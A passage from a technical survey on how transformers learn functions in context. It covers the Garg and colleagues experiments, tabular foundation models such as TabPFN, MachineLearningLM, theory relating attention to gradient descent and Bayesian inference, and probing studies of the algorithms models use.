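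The experiment is therefore good evidence that a transformer can discover a learning method suited to a particular distribution, but weak evidence that its method is better than XGBoost in general. Least squares is optimal for linear functions, but Garg and colleagues point out that the best algorithm for learning such trees is unknown, so no one knows how much the transformer's method could be improved.

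### Could the transformer have memorised the functions?

A model that has trained on 32 million linear functions might have stored many of them and looked up the closest match for each new prompt. Garg and colleagues calculated how well this could work. Let S be the set of training weight vectors and w* the true one. If the model could always pick the best vector in S, its expected error would be

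E[ min over w in S of ‖w − w*‖² / d ]

The researchers estimated this quantity by drawing random vectors. With 32 million vectors in S, it was 0.216, because even that many points are sparse in 20 dimensions. The trained model's error with 40 examples was below 0.001.

In a second experiment, they drew all the training functions from a fixed list of 10,000. Predicting with the best vector on the list would give an error of 0.505, but the trained model did nearly as well as the one trained on 32 million functions. A short enough list does favour memorising, however.

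A model could improve on a single stored vector by combining several, since 20 independent vectors can be combined to make any other. But finding the right combination from the examples amounts to solving the regression problem. The counting argument therefore rules out recall of individual functions, though it doesn't show which method the model uses instead.

### Prompts unlike those in training

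To narrow down which method the model trained on linear functions was using, Garg and colleagues tested it on several kinds of prompt that were not in its training. Least squares has zero error in every row of this table.

| Change to the prompt | Transformer's error with 40 exemplars |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs confined to 10 of the 20 dimensions, in a random orientation | 0.00057 |
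| Each feature has the same sign in all exemplars, but not in the query | 0.004 |
| Weights multiplied by 3 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs multiplied by 2 | 0.043 |
| Inputs divided by 3 | 0.30 |
| Inputs multiplied by 3 | 0.58 |

The third row is evidence that the transformer doesn't use any form of nearest neighbour. If a feature is positive in every exemplar and negative in the query, the exemplars are all far from the query, so copying from the closest ones gives poor answers. Yet the transformer's error rose only slightly in this case. When the query was at right angles to all the exemplars, so that they held no information about it, the model correctly predicted a value close to zero.

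Tests with noisy outputs gave a more specific clue. On these, the error of least squares peaks at around 20 exemplars, where the method has just enough freedom to fit the noise exactly, and then falls. The transformer's error peaked there too and closely followed that of least squares on either side. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty would have been better, but the model had trained only on noiseless data, which gave ridge regression no advantage.

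The model matched least squares on inputs like those in training, but not on some other inputs. Tripling all the inputs and outputs doesn't change the weights that connect them, so least squares still finds those weights, but the transformer's error rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. The transformer also stopped improving after about 10 exemplars when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others.

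Models trained in the same way can also behave differently on prompts unlike their training data. Garg and colleagues trained three models for each of several input dimensions, changing only the random seed. The models' errors were similar on ordinary prompts but varied widely when the inputs were scaled, even in 10 dimensions. The loss measures accuracy only on the training distribution, so a model's behaviour elsewhere depends partly on chance. Larger models were usually more accurate on unfamiliar prompts, but there was no clear trend with size for scaled inputs.

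### From random functions to real tables

If a transformer specializes in the functions it is trained on, it makes sense to choose functions that resemble real problems. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* with TabPFN, a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. Its exemplars are the rows whose value in that column is known, and its queries are the remaining rows. Unlike Garg and colleagues' models, TabPFN can predict class labels as well as numbers.

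All of TabPFN's main training data is synthetic. To make a dataset, the generator builds a random network of causes and effects. It gives each connection a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories. It produces each row by feeding random noise into the start of the network and passing it through. The generator then picks some points in the network as features and one as the target, and may distort or round the values or remove some. Hollmann and colleagues generated about 100 million datasets, hid some of the target values in each, and trained the transformer to predict them. Training took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

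For class labels, the usual loss is −log q(y | x, D), where q is the model's probability for the correct label y given input x and the labelled rows D. The expected loss is lowest when q equals the true probability of the label given x and D, averaged over every data-generating process that could have produced D. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) concludes from this that TabPFN's uncertainty estimates depend closely on the synthetic distribution its designers chose. The same reasoning applies to Garg and colleagues' linear functions, but TabPFN's distribution of functions is much broader.

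The designers also addressed some weaknesses through engineering. TabPFN rescales every feature to a standard mean and spread before the transformer receives it, so multiplying a column by 3 has no effect. Each cell of the table has its own internal representation, which the model updates by comparing it with the other cells in its row and then with those in its column. This makes the order of the rows and columns irrelevant. The success of such a system is therefore due partly to a design made for tables and partly to what a transformer can learn.

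Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. They measured classification performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, and rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset scored 1 and the worst 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest tree-based method. Tuning raised these scores to 0.952 and 0.822. The rescaling can make small differences look large, but other comparisons also favoured TabPFN. With half the training rows, it did as well as CatBoost with all of them. It also outperformed, in 2.8 seconds, a combination of standard methods that had four hours for tuning.

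This result goes further than the one for random trees because the test data came from the real world rather than from the generator. The advantage therefore can't come entirely from having learned quirks of the test distribution. A sufficiently varied set of artificial functions evidently has enough in common with real tables for the learned method to transfer.

The 2025 version of the method took 0.2 seconds to make one prediction from a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, a thousand times longer than CatBoost. Because the method has no fitting stage for a new dataset, the computation happens at prediction time and grows with the square of the number of rows, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains.

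### Current standing of tabular models

The first TabPFN, from 2022, handled 1,000 rows and 100 features. The version released in September 2026 has 220 million parameters and handles a million rows and 6,000 features, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by its developer, Prior Labs. Prior Labs gives it an Elo rating of 1866 on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. The best conventional method, a tuned combination of neural networks called RealMLP, has a rating of 1474, which means the new model would win about nine in ten comparisons between them. Tuned tree-based methods were rated between 1329 and 1404.

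Competitors train their models in much the same way. Google's TabFM trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), and Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* reports that the model consistently outperforms heavily tuned standard methods. Amazon's Mitra models train on data generated by a mix of cause-and-effect networks and collections of trees. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, November 2026) reports that a wider mix of synthetic data put the newest version ahead of all other single models on TabArena. These rankings come from the developers and change every few months, but in all of them, models trained on artificial functions now lead on standard tables.

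Their lead shrinks when the test rows differ systematically from the labelled ones. Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks still do best on very large tables and when the test rows come from a later period or a new group, such as a different hospital. Some tables fall into more than one of these categories. On tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods for both later periods and new groups. For this version, the developers added grouped data to the synthetic training set but also changed the architecture, so the reported results don't show how much each change contributed.

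Results in specific fields are mixed. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Pretrained tabular models were the strongest family, but tree-based methods and tuned neural networks remained competitive and often performed better when time or computing power was limited. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reports the less favourable result stated in its title. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) found that TabFM forecast changes in company earnings more accurately than several tree-based models and a language model fine-tuned for the task.

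### Training a language model on hidden functions

Tabular models don't use what the columns mean, while a language model can often guess the answer from the column names. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the column names and a description of the task, but no examples. Its average AUC on 32 real datasets was 0.71 or 0.72, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. A version of TabPFN-3 with 16 labelled rows scored between 0.73 and 0.75.

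The comparison overstates the language model's performance, because Grushina and colleagues replaced every AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. A model that ranks the classes backwards therefore gets the same score as one that ranks them correctly, even though it had no labels to show that its ranking should be reversed. This probably also explains why GPT-4o-mini scored 0.61 on the simplest of the paper's random synthetic functions. With no exemplars and no meaningful features, a model can't average above 0.5 unless its backwards rankings are reversed afterwards.

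In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aimed to give a language model TabPFN's skill. They continued training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 3 million synthetic classification tasks. The tasks came from random networks of causes and effects, as TabPFN's did, and had 5 to 50 features and 2 to 10 classes. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

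Each prompt was ordinary text containing up to 1,024 exemplars and usually 50 queries. Each exemplar was a line of comma-separated numbers followed by its label. Dong and colleagues converted every feature to a whole number from 0 to 999 using the formula 120z + 500, where z is the number of standard deviations from the feature's mean. This kept prompts short and avoided decimals, which language models sometimes misread by treating 1.11 as larger than 1.9. Training used the usual next-token prediction loss, applied only to the list of answers.

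Training on these tasks from the start can fail because some are so hard that always predicting the most common class is nearly the best strategy. The researchers therefore used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, as a teacher. They discarded tasks on which the forest did no better than simple guessing. For the first million tasks, they also kept only the queries that the forest classified correctly. After this warm-up, the language model also trained on queries the forest had misclassified.

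The main test used 32 real datasets with the feature names removed. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. TabICL is another transformer trained on synthetic tables.

| Model or method | 8 exemplars | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B before the extra training | 51.8 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| MachineLearningLM | 58.4 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.8 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
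| Eight nearest neighbours | 55.3 | 63.4 | 68.1 | 71.1 |
| Random forest | 59.1 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| TabICL | 57.4 | 68.6 | 76.0 | 80.9 |

The differences grow from small at 8 exemplars to large at 512. MachineLearningLM gained 17 points over that range, while GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, gained fewer than 5. Part of the gap between them may come from the prompt format, since MachineLearningLM was trained on millions of prompts with compressed numbers and 50 queries at once. The format may also explain part of the gap to the original Qwen model, but it alone would not easily explain why that gap more than doubled as the number of exemplars increased.

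Dong and colleagues describe the accuracy of their model, MachineLearningLM, as close to that of a random forest. It was 2% lower in relative terms on average, and 3% lower at 512 exemplars. Their forest had only 30 trees, which is few for this method, and a stronger one might have widened the gap. TabICL was 5.6 points more accurate than MachineLearningLM at 512 exemplars, but MachineLearningLM kept its general abilities. It scored 75.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when given 50 exemplars.

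### What carries over to models trained on text

Together, these experiments show that a transformer with fixed weights can learn new functions from its prompt, and that ordinary training methods can produce such a transformer. For linear functions, it can come close to the best possible predictor. MachineLearningLM extends this result to Qwen, a language model that reads numbers as text and splits them into single digits. When a similar model fails on numerical examples, neither the transformer design nor the text format can fully explain the failure.

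The original Qwen model had the same architecture, but with 512 exemplars it was 11 points less accurate than nearest neighbour, so its training on text had evidently not made it good at learning from this kind of prompt. It may have lacked the ability altogether, or had some of it but failed to apply it to long tables of numbers. The small amount of extra training is consistent with both explanations, and accuracy figures can't distinguish between them. Nor can they show whether much larger language models, which train on far more code and data, acquire the ability without this kind of extra training.

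Garg and colleagues suggested that purpose-trained models might indicate an upper limit on what a language model could do with the same examples. The limit would hold only for the distribution the purpose-trained model was trained on. On inputs three times larger than usual, a language model that had learned plain least squares would easily outperform the purpose-trained model.

Even for transformers trained specifically to learn random functions, it remains uncertain which algorithm they use. Their results on unfamiliar prompts rule out nearest neighbour and exact least squares. They might still use an approximate method that either solves the equations directly or improves an estimate step by step.

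## What theory says a transformer can compute from examples

A transformer's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so any learning from the examples has to happen in the calculations that turn the prompt into a prediction. Theorists have worked out which learning algorithms those calculations can perform and, in simple cases, which algorithm training produces. Most of this work concerns attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in the prompt.

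### One layer of attention as one step of gradient descent

At each position in the prompt, a transformer holds a vector of numbers. An attention layer multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to get a key and a value for every exemplar, and a third vector, s, for the position it is updating. (The usual name for s is also "query".) In the simplest version, linear attention, the layer then adds this sum to the position:

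Σᵢ (keyᵢ · s) valueᵢ

Standard attention first applies a softmax to the products keyᵢ · s. The softmax exponentiates the products and divides each result by their total, so the weights on the values are positive and add up to 1.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one layer of linear attention can equal one step of gradient descent on the exemplars. Gradient descent improves a set of weights by moving them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear function with weights w, and an error equal to half the sum of squared differences, one step of size η is

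w_new = w − η Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If the weights start at zero, this becomes w_new = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the query q is

w_new · q = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·q)

This is the attention sum with xᵢ as the key, q as s and ηyᵢ as the value, so the layer can make the prediction without computing w_new separately.

Take the exemplars (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.2. The errors at the start are −2 and −4, so the gradient is −2·1 − 4·2 = −10. The step changes the weight from 0 to 2, and the prediction is 2·3 = 6. Attention multiplies each output by the product of its input and the query, which is 3 for the first exemplar and 6 for the second. The result is 0.2·(2·3 + 4·6) = 6. (The loss in the paper is an average over exemplars, so its learning rate here would be 0.4.)

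One step gives the exact answer only because 0.2 happens to be the ideal step size for these inputs. With a step size of 0.1, the weight would reach 1 and the prediction 3. A second layer can continue from there because the construction also updates the examples, subtracting the new weight's prediction from each output to leave 1 and 2. A second step on these remainders adds 0.1·(1·3 + 2·6) = 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining gap to 6.

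A fixed step size also makes the method sensitive to scale. Tripling every input and output in the example makes the correct answer 18, but a layer with a step size of 0.2 gives 162. This could be why Garg and colleagues' transformer failed on enlarged inputs, where exact least squares would have worked.

### What training finds

To test whether training finds weights that carry out gradient descent, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear functions with 10 features. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. Apart from an arbitrary scaling, its weights were so close to the weights constructed to do gradient descent that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. The trained layer also got worse in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training.

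With more layers, the trained models did better than plain gradient descent. They closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, shrinking them most in the directions where they vary most. Plain gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and the shrinking corrects for this. To match a five-layer model, the researchers had to tune 10 numbers: a step size and a shrinkage strength for each layer.

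Another way to correct for uneven inputs is to put a matrix W between the examples and the query, which makes the prediction η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀWq. This is a step of preconditioned gradient descent, the subject of *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023). *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2024) cites a proof that a linear transformer with the best possible weights for linear regression performs one step of this method.

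Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which fits the theory less well. In the worked example, the products 3 and 6 turn into softmax weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the weighted average of the outputs is 3.9. This is much closer to nearest neighbour, which would answer 4, than to gradient descent. Unless the layer rescales its result, it can't predict more than 4, the largest output in the prompt. The Gaussian-mixtures paper cites a proof that training can turn a one-layer transformer into an exact nearest-neighbour classifier.

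In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a single layer of softmax attention could not match gradient descent. Two attention heads (separate attention calculations within one layer) can come close if the layer subtracts one from the other, which roughly cancels the distortion from the softmax. When inputs and outputs occupied separate positions, as in Garg and colleagues' prompts, a two-layer model apparently used its first layer to copy each output next to its input and its second to take one gradient step. The softmax was useful for the copying, since the researchers could not train this model without one in the first layer.

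### More algorithms, and choosing among them

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, extended the constructions from linear regression to a range of standard methods. They proved that a transformer with suitable weights and enough layers and heads can approximate each method to any accuracy ε.

| Method | Number of layers grows with | Heads per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
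| Ridge regression, including least squares | log(1/ε) | At most 3 |
| Logistic regression | log(1/ε) | Grows with 1/ε² |
| Lasso | 1/ε | At most 2 |

The basic component is again a layer that takes one gradient step. Each step is slightly inexact, but for these methods the errors only add up, so the total error after L steps is at most about L times the error of one step. Logistic regression needs more attention heads because its gradient contains the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which the construction approximates with many straight pieces. Bai and colleagues also constructed a transformer that runs gradient descent on a two-layer neural network, using two transformer layers per step. In that case, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and gradient descent may not find the best-fitting network.

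For logistic regression with d features and k exemplars, the constructed transformer's expected loss exceeds that of the best linear rule by an amount proportional to d/k. No method can improve on this rate in general. However, the number of heads in the proof can grow with d³k, which is about 410,000 for 16 features and 100 exemplars, ignoring constant factors. This is an upper bound, and a real transformer may need far fewer heads, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a transformer of ordinary size is large enough.

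Bai and colleagues also showed that one transformer can choose between algorithms in two ways. It can test the data first, using a single attention layer with six heads to check whether every output is 0 or 1. Later layers can apply logistic regression if so and least squares if not. It can also run several algorithms on some of the examples, compare their errors on the rest, and use the one with the lowest error. Three layers are enough to compare the errors and choose the algorithm.

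The second mechanism is useful when the amount of noise varies between prompts, because the ideal penalty in ridge regression depends on the noise. In an experiment with two noise levels, a single trained transformer came close to the best possible error on both, which ridge regression with any fixed penalty could not do. Transformers trained on only one noise level did worse on the other. The experiment shows that training can produce a transformer that adapts to the noise, but not that it does so by holding back some examples for comparison, as the construction does.

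The paper also gives bounds on how many training prompts such transformers need. These bounds assume that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent on a deep network may not do. They also assume that the training prompts consist of input-output pairs from the functions of interest. The attention in the constructions uses max(0, z) instead of a softmax.

### Learning to classify two clouds of points

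Frei and Vardi (2024, *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*) analysed the training of a simpler model on a specific kind of classification task. Each task has a hidden centre μ, a vector of length R in a random direction. Points of class +1 form a round cloud around μ, and points of class −1 form one around −μ. The best boundary passes midway between the clouds, at right angles to μ.

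The model is a single layer of linear attention with a learned matrix W, and it predicts the sign of

( (1/k) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ )ᵀ W q

Multiplying each input by its label, +1 or −1, moves all the examples into the cluster around μ. Their average therefore estimates μ, and the model compares the query with that average. This computation is also one step of preconditioned gradient descent starting from zero.

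The main theorem rests on several assumptions:

- During training, R is at least a constant multiple of √d, so the clouds are far apart.
- The number of training tasks is ideally at least proportional to d, although about √d tasks can be enough if the test conditions are favourable.
- The training labels contain no errors.
- Gradient descent runs until W has settled in its final direction.

The test tasks can be harder than the training tasks. Their clouds can be closer together, and a fraction p of the labels can be wrong. If the noise in the inputs is equal in all directions, the theorem bounds the error rate, with high probability over the training tasks, by

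p + 2e^(−ck) + 2e^(−cρ√d) + 4e^(−cρR) + 2e^(−cρR²√(k/d))

Here R is the value at test time, c is a constant, and ρ is a factor that shrinks when there are few training tasks. The second term disappears if no labels are wrong.

Doubling the number of features requires twice as many exemplars to keep the last term constant, and halving the separation R requires 16 times as many. If R is well above the fourth root of d, one correctly labelled exemplar can be enough.

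Frei and Vardi also proved that the model can reproduce wrong labels from its prompt and still classify new points well, which they call benign overfitting. When the query is a copy of an exemplar, that exemplar's contribution to the sum includes the squared length of its input, which is roughly d or more. In high dimensions, this outweighs the other exemplars' contributions, so the model repeats the exemplar's label, even a wrong one. For a new point, no single exemplar dominates, and the effects of wrong labels largely average out. Both effects occur when d is large compared with kR² and R is still large enough for good predictions.

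### Where the result holds in practice

In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) trained Frei and Vardi's model with different numbers of features (50 to 1,000), exemplars (5 to 80) and tasks per training step (50 to 2,000). With R fixed at 6.45, accuracy on new tasks reached about 100% in every reported run, but took longer to do so with more features. With five exemplars and 500 features, accuracy started at 75% and reached 99% within 20 steps.

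The theorem's assumption about training is evidently stricter than necessary. With 1,000 features, √d is about 32, so an R of 6.45 is well below what the theorem requires, but the model still learned the tasks. The experiment is weaker evidence of how few training tasks are enough, because the researchers drew new tasks at every step. Even the run with 50 tasks per step had used 1,250 tasks by the time its accuracy reached 100%, more than twice its 500 features.

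Most of these conditions were also easy. If W treats all directions equally, the model's accuracy is approximately

Φ( R² / √(R² + (R² + d)/k) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With R at 6.45 and 20 exemplars, this exceeds 99.9% even for 1,000 features. With R at 2, it would fall from 94% for 50 features to 71% for 1,000.

The formula also explains the one result that the study presents as a difficulty in generalising. With 50 features and an R of 2.12, the model's accuracy stopped at around 95%, which matches the formula. Even a classifier that knew the true centre would score only 98%, because the clouds overlap. The model had therefore learned the tasks about as well as its method allows.

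The limit was sharper when some labels were wrong. With 1,500 features, 20 exemplars and 20% of labels wrong, including query labels, the highest possible score was 80%. The model reached it when R was 8.97. When R was 1.35, it scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although it still reproduced about 75% of the labels in its prompt.

Classifying clouds of points is easier than learning the random linear classifiers used in most tests of language models, because each example's position indicates where the centre of its cloud is. Inputs spread evenly around zero give no information about the boundary without their labels. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) analysed linear attention on this harder problem. The inputs came from one cloud around zero, and each input x had label 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βw·x)), where w is the hidden direction and β sets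 how reliable the labels are.

In this analysis, the model's score for a query is the correct signal multiplied by a constant, plus two kinds of noise. One comes from having few exemplars per feature, and the other from having too few training prompts. The number of training prompts has to grow with d², where d is the number of features. Without a penalty on large weights, training has no finite solution below a threshold of at least 2d² prompts, or 2 million for 1,000 features. The model's probabilities become exactly right only when both exemplars and training prompts are unlimited. Trained linear-attention models closely matched these predictions, but softmax attention models matched them only broadly.

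### The Bayesian account

These results all describe how a model could learn a function from its exemplars. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give a Bayesian theory of the alternative, task recognition, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. A short biography, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then names Marie Curie, the model can infer that the pattern continues and answer "Polish".

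Xie and colleagues call the pattern behind a document its concept. A model that has fitted its training text perfectly would average the predictions of all the concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. As exemplars accumulate, the weight on each wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the weight on the right one. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's error then approaches the lowest possible if they assume two things. The right concept must be one of those behind the training text, and each exemplar must add more evidence for it than is lost because prompts don't read like natural documents, in which "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German", for example.

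The proof applies to text from hidden Markov models, a simple kind of random process, and doesn't depend on attention. In experiments on a small artificial dataset of this kind, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned in context. The ability disappeared when the training text had no underlying concepts.

### When the two accounts differ

The Bayesian account describes which answer a model gives, and gradient descent is one way of computing an answer. Whether they conflict depends on which functions are possible under the model's assumptions and how much probability it assigns to each. The table gives an ideal Bayesian learner's average prediction for the query 3, using the earlier exemplars (1, 2) and (2, 4) and assuming that outputs contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

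| Weights the learner considers possible | Prediction from the two exemplars | Prediction after seeing each 50 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any number, all equally likely | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Any number, normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1 | 5.0 | 5.98 |
| Only 1 or 2.5, equally likely | 6.9 | 7.5 |

Gradient descent can produce the first two rows exactly. One step of size 1/5 gives 6, and one of size 1/6 gives 5. The same holds with more features. As Bai and colleagues note, the Bayesian answer for normally distributed weights and noise is ridge regression, which gradient descent can compute. A transformer that runs gradient descent on such problems could therefore be doing Bayesian inference too.

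The accounts differ in the last row. A learner that recognises only the weights 1 and 2.5 assigns a higher probability to 2.5 as it sees more examples, and never reaches the correct answer. The best test is therefore to train a model on a limited list of tasks and then give it a task outside the list.

*Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) describes a calculation of this kind for linear regression. With long prompts and ample training data, linear attention did better on its training tasks than on new ones when there were fewer training tasks than features, but the difference vanished once there were more. For a predictor that always picks one of its training tasks, the difference shrank far more slowly. The linear attention result fits Garg and colleagues' finding that training on 10,000 functions in 20 dimensions worked nearly as well as training on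 an unlimited supply.

Linear attention could hardly have behaved differently, because its output is a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt, and picking from a list requires a more complicated calculation. But Letey reports that a transformer with softmax attention, which isn't limited in this way, also changed sharply. When training tasks are varied enough, transformers seem more likely to learn a general method than to pick from a list.

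Learning curves are less useful for telling the accounts apart. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a later Bayesian analysis bounds the error by log(m) divided by the prompt length, where m is the number of possible sources. If m is fixed, the bound doesn't depend on the number of features. For random linear classifiers, however, the number of distinguishable rules grows quickly with dimension. Picking out the right linear labelling of 32 points takes about 10 bits of information in two dimensions and about 31 in 16, and each label supplies at most one bit. So a model that identifies its classifier from the full set also needs more exemplars in higher dimensions, as does a model that estimates weights.

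### What weights could do and what text produces

Shen and colleagues also apply their objection about purpose-trained transformers to the constructions. A proof that some weights carry out gradient descent shows what the architecture can express, but not which weights a model learns when it is trained to predict text.

They also argue that the constructed weights differ greatly from those of real models. At the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in two of its matrices zero, far more than in the real model. The construction also divides by the number of in-context examples, and it is unclear how a model would obtain that number. In GPT-J, the weights kept changing during a stretch of training when in-context accuracy barely changed, so the ability can't depend on one exact set of weights.

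These arguments are stronger against the exact construction than against gradient descent in general. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that many sets of weights perform the same calculation, because the result depends only on certain products of the matrices. Expressing the vectors in a different coordinate system would make the zero entries nonzero without changing any prediction. Softmax attention weights also add up to 1, so the attention averages automatically and the model doesn't need to count the examples.

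The stronger argument is that the order of the exemplars affects in-context learning, whereas gradient descent on all the exemplars at once gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues put the same eight exemplars in 10 different orders, LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied considerably. They varied more than the probabilities from versions of the model fine-tuned on the exemplars one at a time. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but the model could still be using an approximate version while also being affected by the exemplars' positions.

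Order is also a problem for the Bayesian account, because an ideal Bayesian learner should ignore the order of examples drawn independently from one task. A related requirement, the martingale property, is that a Bayesian learner's forecasts should not drift on average as it adds its own predictions to the data. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that Falck and colleagues found language models violating this property and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

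Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with actual gradient descent by giving LLaMA-7B one to eight exemplars from four text classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The two methods produced different output probabilities, and prompting was usually more accurate. On news topics, fine-tuning on eight exemplars gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 exemplars to reach 69%. But the theory concerns gradient descent on a small model inside the transformer's calculations, while Shen and colleagues updated either the whole network or part of one layer. They acknowledge that they could not search every possible inner model. A language model can also largely recognise their tasks from training, so the results are little evidence of how it would learn a random function.

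Later theory has moved closer to real architectures by considering softmax attention instead of linear attention. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may classify by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the product xᵢ·q with another measure of similarity between exemplar and query. This doesn't address the difference between training on functions and training on text.

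Chandrupatla and colleagues gave their two-cloud tasks to commercial language models as text. GPT-4o-mini often classified new points with moderate to high accuracy, but was less accurate when asked for the hidden label of one exemplar. They interpret this gap as a difference between generalising and memorising, but it is more likely to come from small samples or the format of the prompt. An exemplar with a hidden label is another query, with one fewer exemplar to learn from, so the two scores should be almost equal. High accuracy on these tasks would not identify the algorithm, because nearest neighbour also classifies new points well when the clouds are far apart.

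## Looking inside models for the algorithm

Different learning algorithms can be equally accurate, so an accuracy score rarely shows which one a model uses. Researchers look for more specific evidence in the model's individual predictions and in the calculations behind them.

The simplest method is to give the same examples to the model and to several known algorithms, then measure which algorithm's predictions are closest to the model's. Even on prompts where the algorithms disagree, a close match doesn't show that the model uses the same algorithm, because different steps can produce nearly the same answers.

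Researchers use probing to look for the intermediate quantities that a candidate algorithm would compute. They choose one such quantity and train a small separate model, the probe, to predict it from the transformer's activations, which are the vectors of numbers that each layer produces at every position in the prompt. If the probe predicts accurately on new prompts, the activations contain information about that quantity. However, the transformer may not use this information, and a powerful probe may do part of the calculation itself.

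Circuit tracing tests which connections between components a transformer uses for a task. The researcher replaces the signal that one component sends to another and records how the output changes. The connections that affect the output make up the circuit for that task. Tracing is laborious, so the most complete accounts are of very small networks.

### Matching predictions to known algorithms

Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions from transformers trained on random linear functions, mostly with eight features. Their main measure was the average squared difference between the outputs of two learners, A and B, given the same exemplars D and query q:

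E[ (A(D, q) − B(D, q))² ]

They also recovered the weights implied by a transformer's answers. They collected its predictions for many queries after the same exemplars, fitted a linear function to those predictions, and compared the fitted weights with those each algorithm would produce.

| Transformer and data | Closest algorithm |
| --- | --- |
| 16 layers, no noise | Least squares |
| 16 layers, noisy outputs | Ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty |
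| 1 layer, no noise | One step of gradient descent, though the match is poor |
| 2 to 4 layers, no noise | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more layers, no noise | Least squares |

The squared difference between the 16-layer model's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of exemplars. With fewer than eight exemplars, the model's predictions followed those of the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Nearest-neighbour methods and a single step of gradient descent matched the model much less closely. On noisy data, the ideal ridge penalty is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the hidden weights. At every noise level the researchers tried, ridge regression matched the transformer best with this penalty.

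These matches leave several algorithms in play. Gradient descent that starts from zero and runs for long enough also ends at the shortest weight vector that fits, so the deep models could be solving the equations directly or improving an estimate in many steps. Ridge regression is also hard to tell apart from gradient descent that stops early. Take a direction in which the squares of the exemplars' inputs add up to s, and assume that the inputs along it are uncorrelated with those in other directions. On noiseless data, the two methods recover these fractions of the true weight in that direction:

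ridge regression with penalty λ: s / (s + λ)

t steps of gradient descent of size η: 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ

With a penalty of 1, ridge regression recovers 67% of the weight where s is 2 and 91% where s is 10. Ten gradient steps of size 0.05 recover 65% and 99.9%. A model with two to four layers that resembles ridge regression may therefore be taking a few gradient steps, especially if the match isn't exact.

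Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out ridge regression one example at a time, using a construction that stores a d × d matrix at a single position. This matrix has 36 distinct entries with 8 features and 136 with 16. The trained models came close to ridge regression with only 16 numbers per position for 8 features and 32 for 16 features. They were probably not storing the whole matrix at one position, so this construction is an unlikely description of what they learned.

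### What the probes recovered

Akyürek and colleagues then trained probes on a model for problems with four features. The probes' targets were Xᵀy, which is the sum of the examples' inputs after multiplying each by its output, and the vector of least-squares weights. The probes recovered both accurately from the later layers but not from the input layer. Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would compute them.

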